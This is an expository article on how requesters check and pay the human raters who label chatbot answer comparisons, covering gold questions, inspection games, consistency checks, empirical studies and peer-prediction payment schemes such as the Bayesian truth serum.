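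The test will still fail about 1.2% of careful raters. If a platform tests its raters every week and removes anyone who fails, a careful rater has about a 45% chance of removal within a year. When guessers are rare, a large share of the people the platform removes will be careful. Out of 1,000 raters, of whom 20 guess, a single test would remove about 19 guessers and 11 careful raters.

Retesting raters who fail prevents most of these mistakes. A careful rater fails both tests only about once in 7,500 attempts, while a guesser still fails both 89% of the time. These figures assume that the two results are independent, which they may not be. If Omar's honest opinions match the answer key only 85% of the time, he will fail nearly one test in five, and a retest based on the same key will be no fairer to him.

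### The value of keeping the job

The threat of removal can motivate raters even when the platform pays no bonus, because a rater with a good job would lose future earnings as well as this week's pay. This partly gets around limited liability, since the platform doesn't have to collect anything from a rater it removes.

Suppose the platform pays Lena a fixed amount for each weekly batch of 200 items, gives her the ten-question test and removes her if she fails. Suppose also that her other options would only just repay her effort, and that the project has a 5% chance of ending each week for unrelated reasons. Then about $42.75 a batch is enough to make careful work pay. That is only $2.75 a week more than her effort is worth, but she can expect to keep earning the extra for months.

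If the project has a 50% chance of ending each week, the platform has to pay about $83. Lena then has little future income to protect, so nearly all of the incentive has to come from the next batch or two. A requester that often ends projects at short notice therefore has to pay more for the same care. Wrongful removal has a similar effect.

### Will the requester really check?

These calculations assume that Lena believes the requester will check as often as it promises. But if she believes this and works carefully, the checks will find very little, and the requester will be tempted to save money by skipping them. If Lena expects that, she will stop reading, and the checks will become worthwhile again.

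Game theorists call this an inspection game, and they have used it to study arms control, tax audits and fare evasion. As von Stengel (2014) explains in *Recursive Inspection Games*, the inspector prefers to inspect only if the other side is cheating, and the other side prefers to cheat only if there is no inspection. Always checking is therefore not stable, and neither is never checking. In equilibrium, the requester checks some items and the rater is careless on some, both unpredictably.

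The equilibrium checking rate is the one that leaves the rater indifferent between care and carelessness. For the bonus per passed check, von Stengel's formula gives

$$p^* = \frac{c}{B(h-l)}$$

which is the smallest checking rate that satisfies the original condition. The rater's rate of carelessness depends on what checks and bad labels cost the requester. Leaving bonuses aside, suppose a check costs $1, an undetected careless label does $10 of damage, and a check prevents that damage. Suppose also that the risk of losing her job would make Lena indifferent at a checking rate of 20%. In equilibrium, the requester checks 20% of items and Lena is careless on 10%. If she were careless more often, the requester would want to check everything, and if she were careless less often, it would want to check nothing. Checks and damage together cost the requester an average of $1 per item.

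The requester does much better if it can commit to a checking rate in advance. Von Stengel shows that the inspector should commit to the same rate as before and the other side will then comply. At exactly 20%, Lena is still indifferent between careful and careless work, but a rate slightly above 20% gives her a reason to be careful. The requester now pays about 20 cents per item for checks and suffers no damage from careless labels. Lena is no worse off than before.

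To commit to checking, the requester must convince raters that it won't skip checks later. Von Stengel imagines a roulette wheel that decides when to inspect, with a probability that the other side can verify. Gold questions are a simpler way to commit, because they are already in the batch when the rater starts and the requester would save little by skipping the check. A trusted check happens after the rater has done the work, when the requester is most tempted to skip it.

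Timing also matters if raters can tell when a check has happened. In von Stengel's main model, the inspector has a limited number of inspections and the other side can count them. Even if the inspector can commit to a strategy, the other side complies only until the inspections run out. A platform that tells raters how many gold questions a batch contains, and marks each one immediately, therefore gives them a reason to stop reading after the last one. If there is only one inspection, it should be equally likely at every point, except that a penalty for getting caught makes it best to inspect the last point with a higher probability. For ten items and a penalty as large as the gain from cheating, the first nine items should each have a 1 in 11 chance of inspection and the tenth a 2 in 11 chance.

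### Raters who aim for the pass mark

Lena could also read most of the items and guess on the rest, instead of treating every item the same way. With the ten-question test, a pass mark of eight and a $43 bonus, her best choice is to read about 85% of the items. Her chance of passing falls from about 99% to 90%, but she saves $6 worth of effort and ends up about $2 better off. The accuracy of her labels falls from 95% to 88%.

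At the same pass mark, the requester would have to raise the bonus to about $141 to make reading everything worth Lena's effort. With a pass mark of nine, about $45 would be enough, but a careful rater would fail about one time in twelve and lose the whole bonus. If the requester instead paid a separate bonus for each passed check, the bonuses would cost about $84 on average, and taking more care would always be worth Lena's effort.

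Many people would accept a smaller, certain sum to avoid a one-in-twelve chance of losing a week's bonus. If raters are risk-averse in this way, the requester has to pay them more on average to make up for the risk. A more accurate test seems the obvious way to reduce that risk, and Liu and colleagues calculate how much each additional gold question helps.

They measure the risk by the variance of the pass-or-fail outcome on a test of *n* gold questions. When nearly everyone passes, this variance roughly equals the chance of failing.

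If raters did not react to the test, the variance would fall exponentially as the requester added questions. For example, someone who is right 95% of the time, and needs 80% to pass, fails about 1.2% of tests with ten questions, 0.26% with 20 and 0.013% with 40. But raters do react, and the theorem says that a bonus contract that gets the rater to choose the requester's ideal level of effort can bring the variance down only in proportion to

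$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n \log n}}$$

In some cases, no contract of this kind can do better. Going from 10 to 40 questions then cuts the variance by a factor of about 2.5, instead of about 90. This comparison is rough, because the theorem describes how quickly the variance falls for large *n* and does not give its exact size.

Raters ease off towards the pass mark as a test becomes more accurate. When a test has few questions, luck matters a lot, so a sensible rater aims well above the mark. With a more accurate test, the same safety margin makes less difference to the chance of passing, so the rater can save effort by cutting it. The requester can keep effort at the ideal level by raising the pass mark, but the rater's margin above it still shrinks.

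The mathematics is easiest to follow when test results have a normal distribution. Let *m* be the rater's margin above the pass mark, *W* the bonus and *E′* the cost of slightly more effort. The rater adds effort until the gain from doing so equals the cost:

$$W\sqrt{\frac{n}{2\pi}}\;e^{-nm^2/2} = E'$$

The left side is a bell curve centred on the pass mark, and the curve becomes taller and narrower as *n* grows. The cost on the right does not grow with *n*, so the two sides stay equal only if the exponential term shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. That requires a margin of about √(log *n* / *n*), at which the chance of failing is proportional to 1/√(*n* log *n*).

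The theorem assumes that the rater is risk-averse, can choose any level of effort within a range, and finds each further improvement at least as hard as the last. It also assumes that pay has upper and lower limits far enough apart to reward any level of effort, that the requester gains less from each further improvement in quality, and that the rater treats gold questions like any other item.

Risk aversion matters most, because without it the variance would cost the requester nothing. Liu and colleagues note that a single test question would then be enough. This is true in their model, but the requester in the earlier examples would still have to pay the surplus when it can't fine anyone.

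It also matters that raters can choose any level of effort. If they could choose only between a few fixed levels, the exponential rate would return, because a test with enough questions could tell those levels apart almost perfectly. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues call such a restriction unnatural for this kind of work, and they are probably right, since a rater with 200 items can read 170 of them as easily as all or none.

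### Better questions or more of them?

Extra test questions still help under an all-or-nothing bonus, but the benefit shrinks quickly. By the same rough measure, doubling a test from 100 to 200 questions reduces the variance by only about a third.

Additional test questions help the requester more if it pays for each correct answer. Liu and colleagues compare both schemes with an ideal in which the requester can see the rater's effort directly. If pay depends on the average result over the test questions, the shortfall from this ideal is proportional to 1/*n*, so doubling the number of questions halves it. They prove that no other contract can improve on this rate, though one might reduce the shortfall by a constant factor.

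In its work on gold questions, the same team points out one advantage of an all-or-nothing bonus. The requester can keep a rater's effort close to a chosen standard by setting the pass mark, which paying by the average does not guarantee. A requester that needs every rater to reach a minimum standard may therefore accept the bonus's greater risk, or combine a modest pass mark with payment for each correct answer.

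Clearer questions can help more than additional ones. In Liu and colleagues' model, the effect of adding questions depends on how much each result reveals about effort. For example, a fully careful rater might get a clear gold question right 95% of the time and an ambiguous one right 65% of the time, while a guesser gets either right half the time. For a rater who reads 80% of the items, one clear question then provides as much information about effort as roughly 18 ambiguous ones.

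Liu and colleagues recommend using between a few tens and about a hundred gold questions, partly because raters can game a smaller set more easily. If each item takes 20 cents' worth of effort, a hundred gold questions would take up $20 worth of each rater's work and give the requester no new labels. That is a modest cost for a rater who labels thousands of items, but it would add 50% to the work of a rater who labels only 200 other items.

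## Do checks and bonuses improve labels in practice?

The examples of gold questions assumed that a careful rater passes 95% of checks. That is realistic when one answer contains a false legal deadline, but too high for many comparisons of chatbot answers, because careful people disagree about them. Omar read both answers about the boiler and preferred the longer one. If the requester checks his label against that of an expert who likes short answers, Omar fails, as a rater who tossed a coin might.

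Experts have trouble with these comparisons too. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that a research team collecting comparisons to train reward models repeatedly found pairs so ambiguous or subjective that even trained raters could not confidently say which answer was better.

### What a mismatch with an expert shows

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues use a simple model of attention to work out how much a requester can learn from such checks. A rater attends to each comparison with probability θ and otherwise tosses a coin. An attentive rater picks answer A with probability *p*, so overall the rater picks A with probability

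$$\theta p + \frac{1-\theta}{2}$$

Suppose that attentive raters and the expert each pick A 90% of the time. A rater who reads every comparison attentively then agrees with the expert on 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²). One who reads only half agrees on 66%, and one who reads none agrees on 50%. Even a fully attentive rater therefore fails 18% of checks. The rater who ignores half the comparisons fails 34%, so a single mismatch is less than twice as likely from that rater as from the attentive one.

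If attentive raters split evenly between the two answers, every rater agrees with the expert half the time, whatever their θ. The requester then can't learn anything about attention from the check, even by repeating it.

More checks help when there is a clear majority view. With a 90/10 split, 20 expert checks catch most raters who never read. If raters must match the expert on at least 14 of the 20 to pass, one who picks at random passes about 6% of the time and a fully attentive one fails about 5% of the time. Telling a fully attentive rater from one who skips one comparison in five takes about 450 checks, with a 5% risk of error in each direction.

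Liu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from real comparisons. They used reward models to estimate how people would split on each pair in four datasets, then calculated the smallest error any test could achieve. For three datasets, a requester would need to check 100 to 500 labels per rater to reduce the error to a reasonable level. The fourth needed far fewer because most of its pairs had a clear winner. These figures are optimistic because the researchers assumed that the checker knows exactly how the population would split on every pair.

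If a rater labels 1,000 pairs a week, the requester would have to pay an expert to examine a few hundred of them. As Liu and colleagues point out, a requester that can afford this could have the experts do the labelling instead, but then it would need a way to check the experts.

### Asking the same rater twice

A requester can avoid penalising Omar for his taste by showing him some pairs twice and checking whether his two labels for each pair match. How well this works depends on why attentive raters split 90/10.

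One possibility is that each of them is somewhat unsure, and would pick A on nine occasions out of ten. If the two choices are independent, the labels match with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + 2\theta^2\left(p - \frac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

The probability that a rater gives the same answer when a question is repeated is 0.82 for a rater who always attends, 0.58 for one who attends half the time and 0.50 for one who never does. If attentive raters are equally likely to pick either answer, the probability is 0.50 for everyone, so neither repeating the question nor asking an expert helps identify inattentive raters.

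The other possibility is that nine raters in ten firmly prefer A and the tenth firmly prefers B. Liu and colleagues assume something closer to this. In their model, attentive raters nearly always give the same label when asked twice, even on a pair that divides the population evenly, and in their main simulations the two labels match 99% of the time. If raters behave this way, repeated questions work well on the pairs where expert checks fail.

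The table compares these cases. The last column shows roughly how many checks it takes to distinguish a rater who is always attentive from one who is attentive 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of error in each direction.

| Check | Matches if the rater always attends | Attends half the time | Never attends | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's label, 90/10 split | 82% | 66% | 50% | 450 |
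| Repeated question, each attentive rater picks A 90% of the time | 82% | 58% | 50% | 150 |
| Repeated question, attentive raters nearly always repeat themselves | 99% | 75% | 50% | 60 |
| Expert's label or repeated question, every choice a 50/50 toss-up | 50% | 50% | 50% | No number is enough |

Liu and colleagues argue that attentive raters should be consistent, but did not measure how consistent these raters are. Under the paper's formula, repeated questions lose their advantage over expert checks with a 90/10 split once attentive raters contradict themselves on 18% of repeats.

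Ghafouri and colleagues examined rater consistency in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses out of 100. They compared pairs of nearly identical exchanges scored by the same person. In 20% of 683 pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points. An appendix puts the rate at 55% of almost 44,000 pairs for what appears to be the same similarity threshold, and the paper does not explain the difference.

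Both rates make 99% consistency look optimistic, although neither measures how often an attentive rater would change their choice between two answers. Some of these people were probably not paying attention, and a 15-point change in a score may not change which answer someone prefers.

How well a repeated question works as a check also depends on its content. Of 44 cases in which someone gave clearly different scores to exactly the same exchange, Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 to content that gave people little to have a preference about. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A requester who repeated that exchange as a check might dismiss a good rater who had no settled opinion about it.

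### Consistent but careless

A high match rate between the two showings does not show that a rater is honest, since Lena gets a perfect one by always clicking the longer answer. The requester can catch a rater who always clicks the first answer by swapping the order for the second showing, but this won't catch Lena. Carl, who picks the answer he expects his colleagues to like, will also be consistent if he predicts their preferences well.

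Bonuses for consistency could make labels worse. Suppose a platform pays raters according to how often their repeated labels match. A rater who has been choosing at random can earn the full bonus by clicking the longer answer every time, which takes no more effort. This change would leave the requester worse off, because random labels mostly shrink the gap between two answers' scores, while a consistent bias towards long answers can put the worse answer ahead.

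Liu and colleagues' simulations leave out this response because their careless raters always choose at random. In the simulations, a requester generally did better by paying for self-consistency than for agreement with an expert, especially on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset on which preferences were often close to evenly split. This result is a good reason to try repeated questions, but it is weak evidence about how paid raters would behave, because it comes from a model of raters rather than an experiment in which people could look for the easiest way to earn the bonus.

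Repeated questions are cheap enough to use alongside other checks. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between so raters are less likely to remember their first answer. In their example, five raters label 2,000 items each at 50 cents a label. Repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 budget and gives each rater 100 repeats.

They also recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. That is enough to catch most raters who answer at random, but not enough to show whether a rater skips one item in five. To catch Lena, the requester still needs some gold questions on which the longer answer is wrong.

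### What happens when a requester drops inconsistent raters

When Ghafouri and colleagues removed inconsistent raters from the PluriHarms dataset, 18.6% of harmfulness verdicts flipped. No rater saw the same prompt twice, so this result does not show whether repeated questions work as a check.

Instead, they grouped the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each rater's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation they would expect in a random selection of the same rater's scores:

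$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within a theme}}{\text{expected variance in random sets of the rater's scores}}$$

A high value can mean that the rater answers erratically, or that the rater notices differences between prompts on the same theme. Suppose Omar scores eight prompts about drugs. He gives 10 to the four that ask how to avoid an overdose and 90 to the four that ask how to make something dangerous. Another rater sees the word "drugs" and gives all eight an 80. If the two raters' scores vary about equally on other themes, Omar will look much less consistent, even though he read the prompts more carefully.

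Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether inconsistency affects the final verdict by repeatedly drawing panels of five raters and taking the majority view on each prompt. When they drew only from the more consistent half of the raters, 17 verdicts differed from those of panels drawn from all raters, compared with 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half.

The paper doesn't give the total number of prompts in this analysis, so it is unclear where 18.6% comes from. It could be 17 out of about 91 prompts, or all 28 flips out of about 150. In the second case, dropping the less consistent raters would have flipped only about 11% of verdicts. The paper also doesn't report how many verdicts flip when the panels come from a random half of the raters. Without that comparison, we can't tell how many of the 17 flips come from inconsistency and how many from close calls that almost any change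 of panel could reverse.

The abstract also describes filtering as shifting mean ratings by over 13 points, but 13.2 points is the difference between the more consistent and less consistent halves. If the halves are the same size, dropping one moves the overall mean by only about 6.6 points.

That is still a large effect. Less consistent raters also tended to judge prompts to be less harmful, with a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average harm score. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters bias the verdicts towards permissiveness. But people who judge each request on its details may also be more permissive than people who object to a whole topic, and this measure could count them as inconsistent. Filtering them out would then remove a point of view from the data.

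There is also no obvious cutoff for filtering out inconsistent raters. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency varied continuously across raters, with no separate cluster of bad ones, and that demographic and psychological traits barely predicted it. They say it is still unclear whether filtering would improve a reward model.

Ghafouri and colleagues get closer to a real consistency test by comparing prompts that make the same request in different words. Across three such pairs, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of 281 comparisons. One rater gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. They attribute this to the rater forming an opinion on the spot, but I would not rule out that the rater moved the slider by mistake or misread the scale. Either way, at least one of the two scores is useless to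 the requester. The sample is small, though, and a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

### Gold questions chosen by a reward model

If most comparisons are ambiguous, the requester needs a way to find the ones that aren't. In their gold-question study, Liu and colleagues use a reward model to estimate the probability that people would prefer answer A, and the requester picks the pairs for which this probability is closest to 0 or 1. These gold questions look like the other items because they are drawn from the same set. This helps because a gold question stops working as a check once raters can recognise it.

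Liu and colleagues tested the idea on six datasets of labeled comparisons. In most datasets, the reward model matched the existing label more than 90% of the time on the tenth of pairs where it was most certain. Two other reward models gave similar results. The labels in one dataset, UltraFeedback, came from GPT-4, so the agreement there is between two AI models and tells us little about people.

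Accuracy of 90% may not be enough for a test that determines someone's pay. If a requester drew ten gold questions at random from such a set, there would be about a 65% chance that at least one answer in the key contradicts the original rater. Some of those contradictions would be the rater's mistake and others the model's. Liu and colleagues suggest having human experts review the questions the model selects, which should remove many of the bad ones without much work because the list is short.

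The requester may also select raters who share the reward model's faults. Suppose the model overrates long, fluent answers. The pairs it is most certain about will include some where it prefers the longer answer, and in a few of these the longer answer is wrong. Lena passes those questions, while a rater who spots the error fails. The requester then trains the next reward model on labels from the raters who passed, so that model may inherit the same bias.

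This problem is worst when the requester is buying human labels to correct the model. Expert review helps only if the experts look for the model's known weaknesses, since they too can mistake a confident wrong answer for a right one. Gold questions that people wrote or chose independently of the model would also help.

### Ninety raters on Prolific

Liu and colleagues then tried their gold questions on 90 people from Prolific. Each person compared nine pairs of chatbot answers and chose the safer one in each. Seven pairs were ordinary items, though Liu and colleagues had picked ones where the safer answer was fairly clear. The other two were gold questions, which they chose because a reward model was more than 99.99% certain about them.

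Half of the raters saw these two questions unchanged, and the other half saw them with an added instruction to select a particular response, which survey researchers often use to check that people are reading. Everyone received £1, plus a 50p bonus if they got both gold questions right, and knew that the bonus depended on an attention check.

The table shows how accurate the raters were on the seven ordinary items.

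| Type of gold question | Passed both | Failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

In both groups, raters who passed did better on the other items than those who failed. The gap was larger with realistic questions, and Liu and colleagues conclude that these are better for identifying good raters.

The direction of the difference makes sense, but the evidence for it is weak. Each of the seven ordinary items is worth 14 points, so the two gaps differ by less than a third of one item. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 15 points and ten of the 45 raters in each group failed, the difference between the gaps would have a standard error of 7 to 8 points, almost twice the difference Liu and colleagues observed. They do not report a significance test for this difference.

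Some careful raters may also have failed the instructed questions. Liu and colleagues chose the required response at random, so it was sometimes the less safe one. One question they print asks how to make an ex-partner feel bad on social media, and its instruction is to select the response that explains how. A conscientious rater might refuse, because the task was to choose the safer response. Counting such raters as failures would shrink the gap, regardless of how well the questions were hidden.

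Raters who failed a gold question still had an accuracy of 81.1%, so they were not simply guessing. If fully attentive raters get 95% of the ordinary items right, the attention model implies that those who failed were attending about 69% of the time, compared with about 94% for those who passed the realistic questions. A requester who threw away all the labels from those who failed would lose many good ones. Requesters could instead give those labels less weight or test the raters again. Two questions are also too few to screen out guessers reliably, because someone who tosses a coin has a one-in-four chance of getting both right.

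The experiment tests whether gold questions can detect careless raters. It does not test whether paying for correct answers makes raters more careful, because both groups had the same bonus. Liu and colleagues suggest that the gap is larger because realistic questions influence behaviour more. But a gap between those who pass and those who fail would appear even if nobody changed how they worked, because some people were careful to begin with.

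### Does paying for accuracy raise it?

In *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*, Mason and Watts (2009) offered different pay to comparable groups of Mechanical Turk workers, who put images in order or solved word puzzles. Higher pay led people to do more work, but the work was no more accurate. Those who earned more also thought their work was worth more, so they did not feel better rewarded than the others.

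The payment condition predicts this for an increase in flat pay. Mason and Watts did find that pay structure affected quality. Workers did better work for less money when they had to meet a quota to get paid than when they were paid a little for each piece.

Ho, Slivkins and colleagues (2015) tested bonuses for quality more directly in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*. In randomised experiments on Mechanical Turk, they offered some workers a bonus if their work met a set standard. This improved quality on tasks such as proofreading, where someone who looks for longer finds more mistakes. The exact standard did not matter much, but the bonus had to be large enough to get workers' attention. Bonuses made no difference on other tasks, and Ho and colleagues concluded that bonuses work only when extra effort produces better results.

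They also found that workers on flat pay expected requesters to reject very poor work. Flat pay on such a platform therefore already includes some incentive for quality, so comparing it with a bonus may understate how much incentives matter overall.

Liu and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Christopher Harris, which found that rewards based on gold questions made workers more accurate on recruitment tasks.

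These studies involved proofreading, puzzles and recruitment, so we have to infer how their results apply to comparisons of chatbot answers. A bonus might have led Ruth to catch the false deadline in the boiler example, but it is unlikely to help anyone decide which of two friendly, accurate letters is better.

For some comparisons, better tools may improve labels more than higher pay. *Skywork-Reward-V2* found that people working with language models produced better comparisons than people working alone, particularly on objective questions, where the models could help with fact-checking. But a rater with a chatbot may simply copy its choice.

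Another option is to pay raters to admit when they don't know. Liu and colleagues mention a scheme by Shah and Zhou (2016), which uses gold questions to reward workers for answering when they are confident and skipping when they aren't. This would suit the Google rater who had to assess an answer about astrophysics, but the requester must be willing to accept blanks.

Predicting which incentive will work best is difficult. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2016) asked people to forecast the results of an experiment with nearly 10,000 Mechanical Turk workers. The experiment compared 18 methods of motivating people to put effort into a simple task, some with money and some without. The forecasters saw the results for three payment levels and predicted the results for the other 15 methods.

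Individual forecasters were only moderately good at ranking the 15 incentives by how much effort they would produce, with an average correlation of about 0.4 between their ranking and the true one. The correlation was much higher for averaged forecasts, at 0.83 for 208 academic experts and 0.95 for 762 Mechanical Turk workers. However, the workers were worse than the experts at predicting how much effort people would make.

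A requester could use this result by describing several payment schemes to a large group of raters and asking which would make people work hardest. The result may not carry over to labelling, because the experiment measured effort and not accuracy. Raters might correctly predict that a bonus for consistency would motivate people, but not mention that people would respond by clicking the longer answer.

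A direct test on chatbot comparisons would be inexpensive. The requester would randomly assign raters to flat pay or to a bonus for gold questions, then compare the groups' accuracy on other items that have known answers but don't affect pay. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, about 400 raters per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a three-point improvement. At the rates in Liu and colleagues' experiment, this would cost at most £1,200 in pay, plus the platform's fees.

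The flat-pay group should get the same average pay as the bonus group, so that the comparison isolates the effect of tying pay to accuracy. Including some items where the longer answer is wrong and some where the reward model is wrong would also help. Without them, a bonus could appear to improve accuracy when it has only taught people to agree with whoever wrote the key.

### How often dataset builders check

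In *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2024), Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych reviewed how researchers managed annotation quality in 591 papers that introduced text datasets. They judged quality management to be good or excellent in most of the papers but subpar in 30%. They also found common errors in how researchers measured agreement between raters and estimated the share of wrong labels.

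The review counts many practices besides gold questions and bonuses as quality management, such as training raters and resolving disagreements, so a project can get a good overall rating without testing its raters or paying them for accuracy. The review covers published datasets, whose creators expect other researchers to read about their methods. AI companies keep much of their preference data private and have less reason to describe how they checked it.

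Liu and colleagues' gold-question study gives a less favourable picture of the data used to train chatbots. They write that the current system relies on an "honor code" or on cumbersome expert checks, and that engineers usually treat the resulting labels as correct. They don't support this with a survey, but one of them works at Meta, which has collected many such labels for its own models.

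## How can honesty be rewarded when nobody knows the right answer?

If nobody knows which label is right, the requester has to compare raters' labels with one another. The simplest method, output agreement, pays a rater when their label matches another rater's.

### Paying for a match

Output agreement became well known through the ESP Game, in which two people see the same picture online, type words that describe it and score when they both type the same word. The players can't talk to each other, so describing the picture is the obvious way to score. The game has collected labels for over 100 million images, according to *Information Elicitation Sans Verification* (Waggoner and Chen, 2013).

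However, the best word is the one a partner is likely to type, which may not be the most accurate. In Lehmann's example, a player recognises an Iberian lynx but doubts that her partner knows the species, so she does better to type "lynx". The game bans some words for each picture, but even if it bans "lynx", "cat" may give her a better chance of a match than the species name.

Waggoner and Chen prove that output agreement elicits the answer that follows from common knowledge, meaning what all the players know, know that the others know, and so on. That is good enough for finding out whether a photo contains a cat, but not for finding a false legal deadline that one rater in five notices, because a rater who notices it has the same reason as Carl to side with the majority. One exception, which Lehmann mentions, is that raters who overestimate how many others share their opinion, as people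 often do, may answer honestly because they think it is the best way to match.

For numerical ratings, the requester can compare each rater with the average of all the ratings instead of one other person's rating. If a rater thinks that everyone else is honest and that the average is closer to the truth than her own estimate, her estimate is her best guess of the average. This gives most people a reason to be honest, but not the lynx expert, who knows she is better informed than the crowd.

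Waggoner and Chen also show that no payment scheme can solve this problem in general. A requester can't always make honesty the raters' best choice unless it knows how their information is related or can rule out some kinds of information. Every scheme that improves on output agreement therefore relies on some assumption about the raters, and a requester has to judge whether that assumption holds for its own raters.

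### Two kinds of house

Peer prediction pays a rater according to how her report relates statistically to other raters' reports. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser published the first such scheme in 2005. Lu, Xu and colleagues explain in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* that the requester turns each rater's report into a forecast of what another rater will report, then pays her for the forecast's accuracy. The rater only has to say what she saw. If she lies, the forecast is less accurate and she earns less.

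Gao, Mao and colleagues, in *Trick or Treat*, illustrate a later version of this scheme with a Halloween story. Children visit a house that is equally likely to be one of two types, both of which give out M&M's (M) and gummy bears (G). M&M's make up 20% of the candies at the first type and 70% at the second. Each child secretly receives one random candy, without knowing the type of house. A clown then asks each child which candy they got, and pays them based on their answer and another child's.

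| | Peer reports M | Peer reports G |
|---|---|---|
| Child reports M | $1.50 | $0.10 |
| Child reports G | $0.30 | $1.20 |

The house is like an item to label, and the candy is like a rater's signal. If a child gets an M, there is a 78% chance that the house is the second type (0.7 / 0.9), so the chance that another child also got an M is 59%. If the child gets a G, the chance that another child got an M is only 34%.

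If the other child is honest, a child with an M expects $0.92 from telling the truth (0.59 × $1.50 + 0.41 × $0.10) and $0.67 from lying. A child with a G expects $0.90 from telling the truth and $0.57 from lying. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium.

The payments work because a child does better by reporting M only if they think the other child is more than 48% likely to report M. The two estimates, 59% and 34%, fall on either side of this cutoff. Paying a flat dollar for matching would also work here, because its cutoff is 50%.

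If the two types of house instead give out M&M's 60% and 90% of the time, even a child with a G thinks there is a 66% chance that another child got an M. With the same payments, that child expects $1.02 from lying and $0.61 from telling the truth, so the scheme once again rewards guessing the majority. The clown can fix this by moving the cutoff, but only if he knows roughly how often each type of house gives out each candy. Similarly, a requester would need to know how often raters form each opinion of good and bad chatbot answers, which few requesters know in advance, and the raters would have to believe the same figures.

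Even with the right payments, the children can earn more by ignoring their candy. If they all say M every time, each gets $1.50, compared with an average of $0.91 when they are all honest. No child gains by being the only one to switch, because a child who says G while everyone else says M gets only $0.30. This is an uninformative equilibrium, in which reports do not depend on what the raters observed.

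*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof by Jurca and Faltings for the case of two raters, one item and two possible signals. In that case, any scheme that asks only for the signal and makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more. The paper notes the worry that a requester who introduces peer prediction to encourage honesty could end up teaching honest raters to misreport.

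More raters help because, with four children, the clown can make each payment depend on what all three of the others say. In one of Gao and colleagues' examples, a child who says M gets $1.50 if exactly two of the other three also say it, but $0.15 if all three do. Children who all say M then get $0.15 each, while honest children average $0.50. But the clown still needs to know the proportions of candy to work out the payments.

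### Answers that are surprisingly common

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, doesn't require the requester to know the right answer. The requester asks each rater for their own answer and for a prediction of what share of the other raters will give each possible answer. The requester then pays more for answers that are "surprisingly common", meaning more common than the raters predicted.

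Let $\bar{x}_k$ be the share of raters who give answer *k*, and $\bar{y}_k$ the geometric mean of their predictions of that share. A rater who gives answer *k* and predicts a share $y_j$ for each answer *j* scores

$$\log\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k} + \alpha\sum_j \bar{x}_j\log\frac{y_j}{\bar{x}_j}$$

The first term is the reward for a surprisingly common answer. The second is zero if the rater's predictions are exactly right and negative otherwise, and the requester chooses its weight, α.

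An unpopular answer can score well. If 30% of raters prefer the short letter about the boiler when the typical prediction was 15%, each of them gets about 0.69 from the first term. If the other 70% prefer the long letter when the typical prediction was 85%, each of them loses about 0.19.

Honesty is rewarded because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Suppose a large number of children visit one of the original houses. Those with an M predict that 59% of the others have an M, while those with a G predict that 34% do. A child with an M therefore expects the typical prediction for M to be too low, because it includes the guesses of children with a G. A child with a G expects the same for G, so each child expects their own candy to be surprisingly common.

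At the second type of house, 70% of the children have an M, but the typical prediction is only about 50%. Reporting M scores 0.34 and reporting G scores −0.46. The children don't know which type of house they are at, so their expected scores average over both types. Children with an M expect to score 0.12 if they are honest and −0.29 if they lie, and children with a G expect 0.08 and −0.37. Both groups therefore expect to do better by being honest, and the clown did not need to know any of the proportions to achieve this.

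This argument requires all the raters to start with the same beliefs, so that their predictions differ only because their opinions do. Suppose Omar prefers the long letter but is convinced that his colleagues overestimate how many people like long letters. He will expect fewer people to choose the long letter than his colleagues predict, so he can expect to do better by choosing the short one.

*Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) points out two other weaknesses. The scheme needs very many raters, because the shares in the formula must be close to those in the whole population. Also, Prelec's proof shows that raters score at least as high in the honest equilibrium as in any other, but not that they score higher. For example, if α is 1, the scores always add up to zero, so raters as a group gain nothing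 from honesty.

Later versions work with fewer raters. Kong and Schoenebeck's own scheme needs only a handful. It rewards each rater for agreement but the group as a whole for disagreement. If raters secretly coordinate, each has a reason to use their knowledge of the others' plans to agree more, which lowers the whole group's earnings. Honesty pays strictly more than any other equilibrium in which everyone follows the same strategy, except one where they all swap the labels and say G when they mean M.

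They also prove that no scheme of this general kind can always pay more for honest reports than for reports in which everyone swaps the labels. Swapped reports contain just as much information, and a requester who doesn't know how common each candy is can't tell them from honest ones. This is a minor problem in practice, because the raters would all have to agree to pick the answer they think is worse.

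A bigger practical problem is that raters have to give both a label and a prediction. Shnayder and colleagues think requesters are more likely to adopt schemes that ask only for the label, because asking for predictions makes the interface cumbersome and people reason badly about probabilities. Predictions about every comparison would also add to the rater's work, and would keep reminding Carl of what his colleagues want.

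### Using several items

*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) has raters label several items, which avoids having to ask them to predict each other's answers. It assumes that a rater's accuracy depends on effort. If two raters read the same item, their labels for it should match more often than their labels for two unrelated items.

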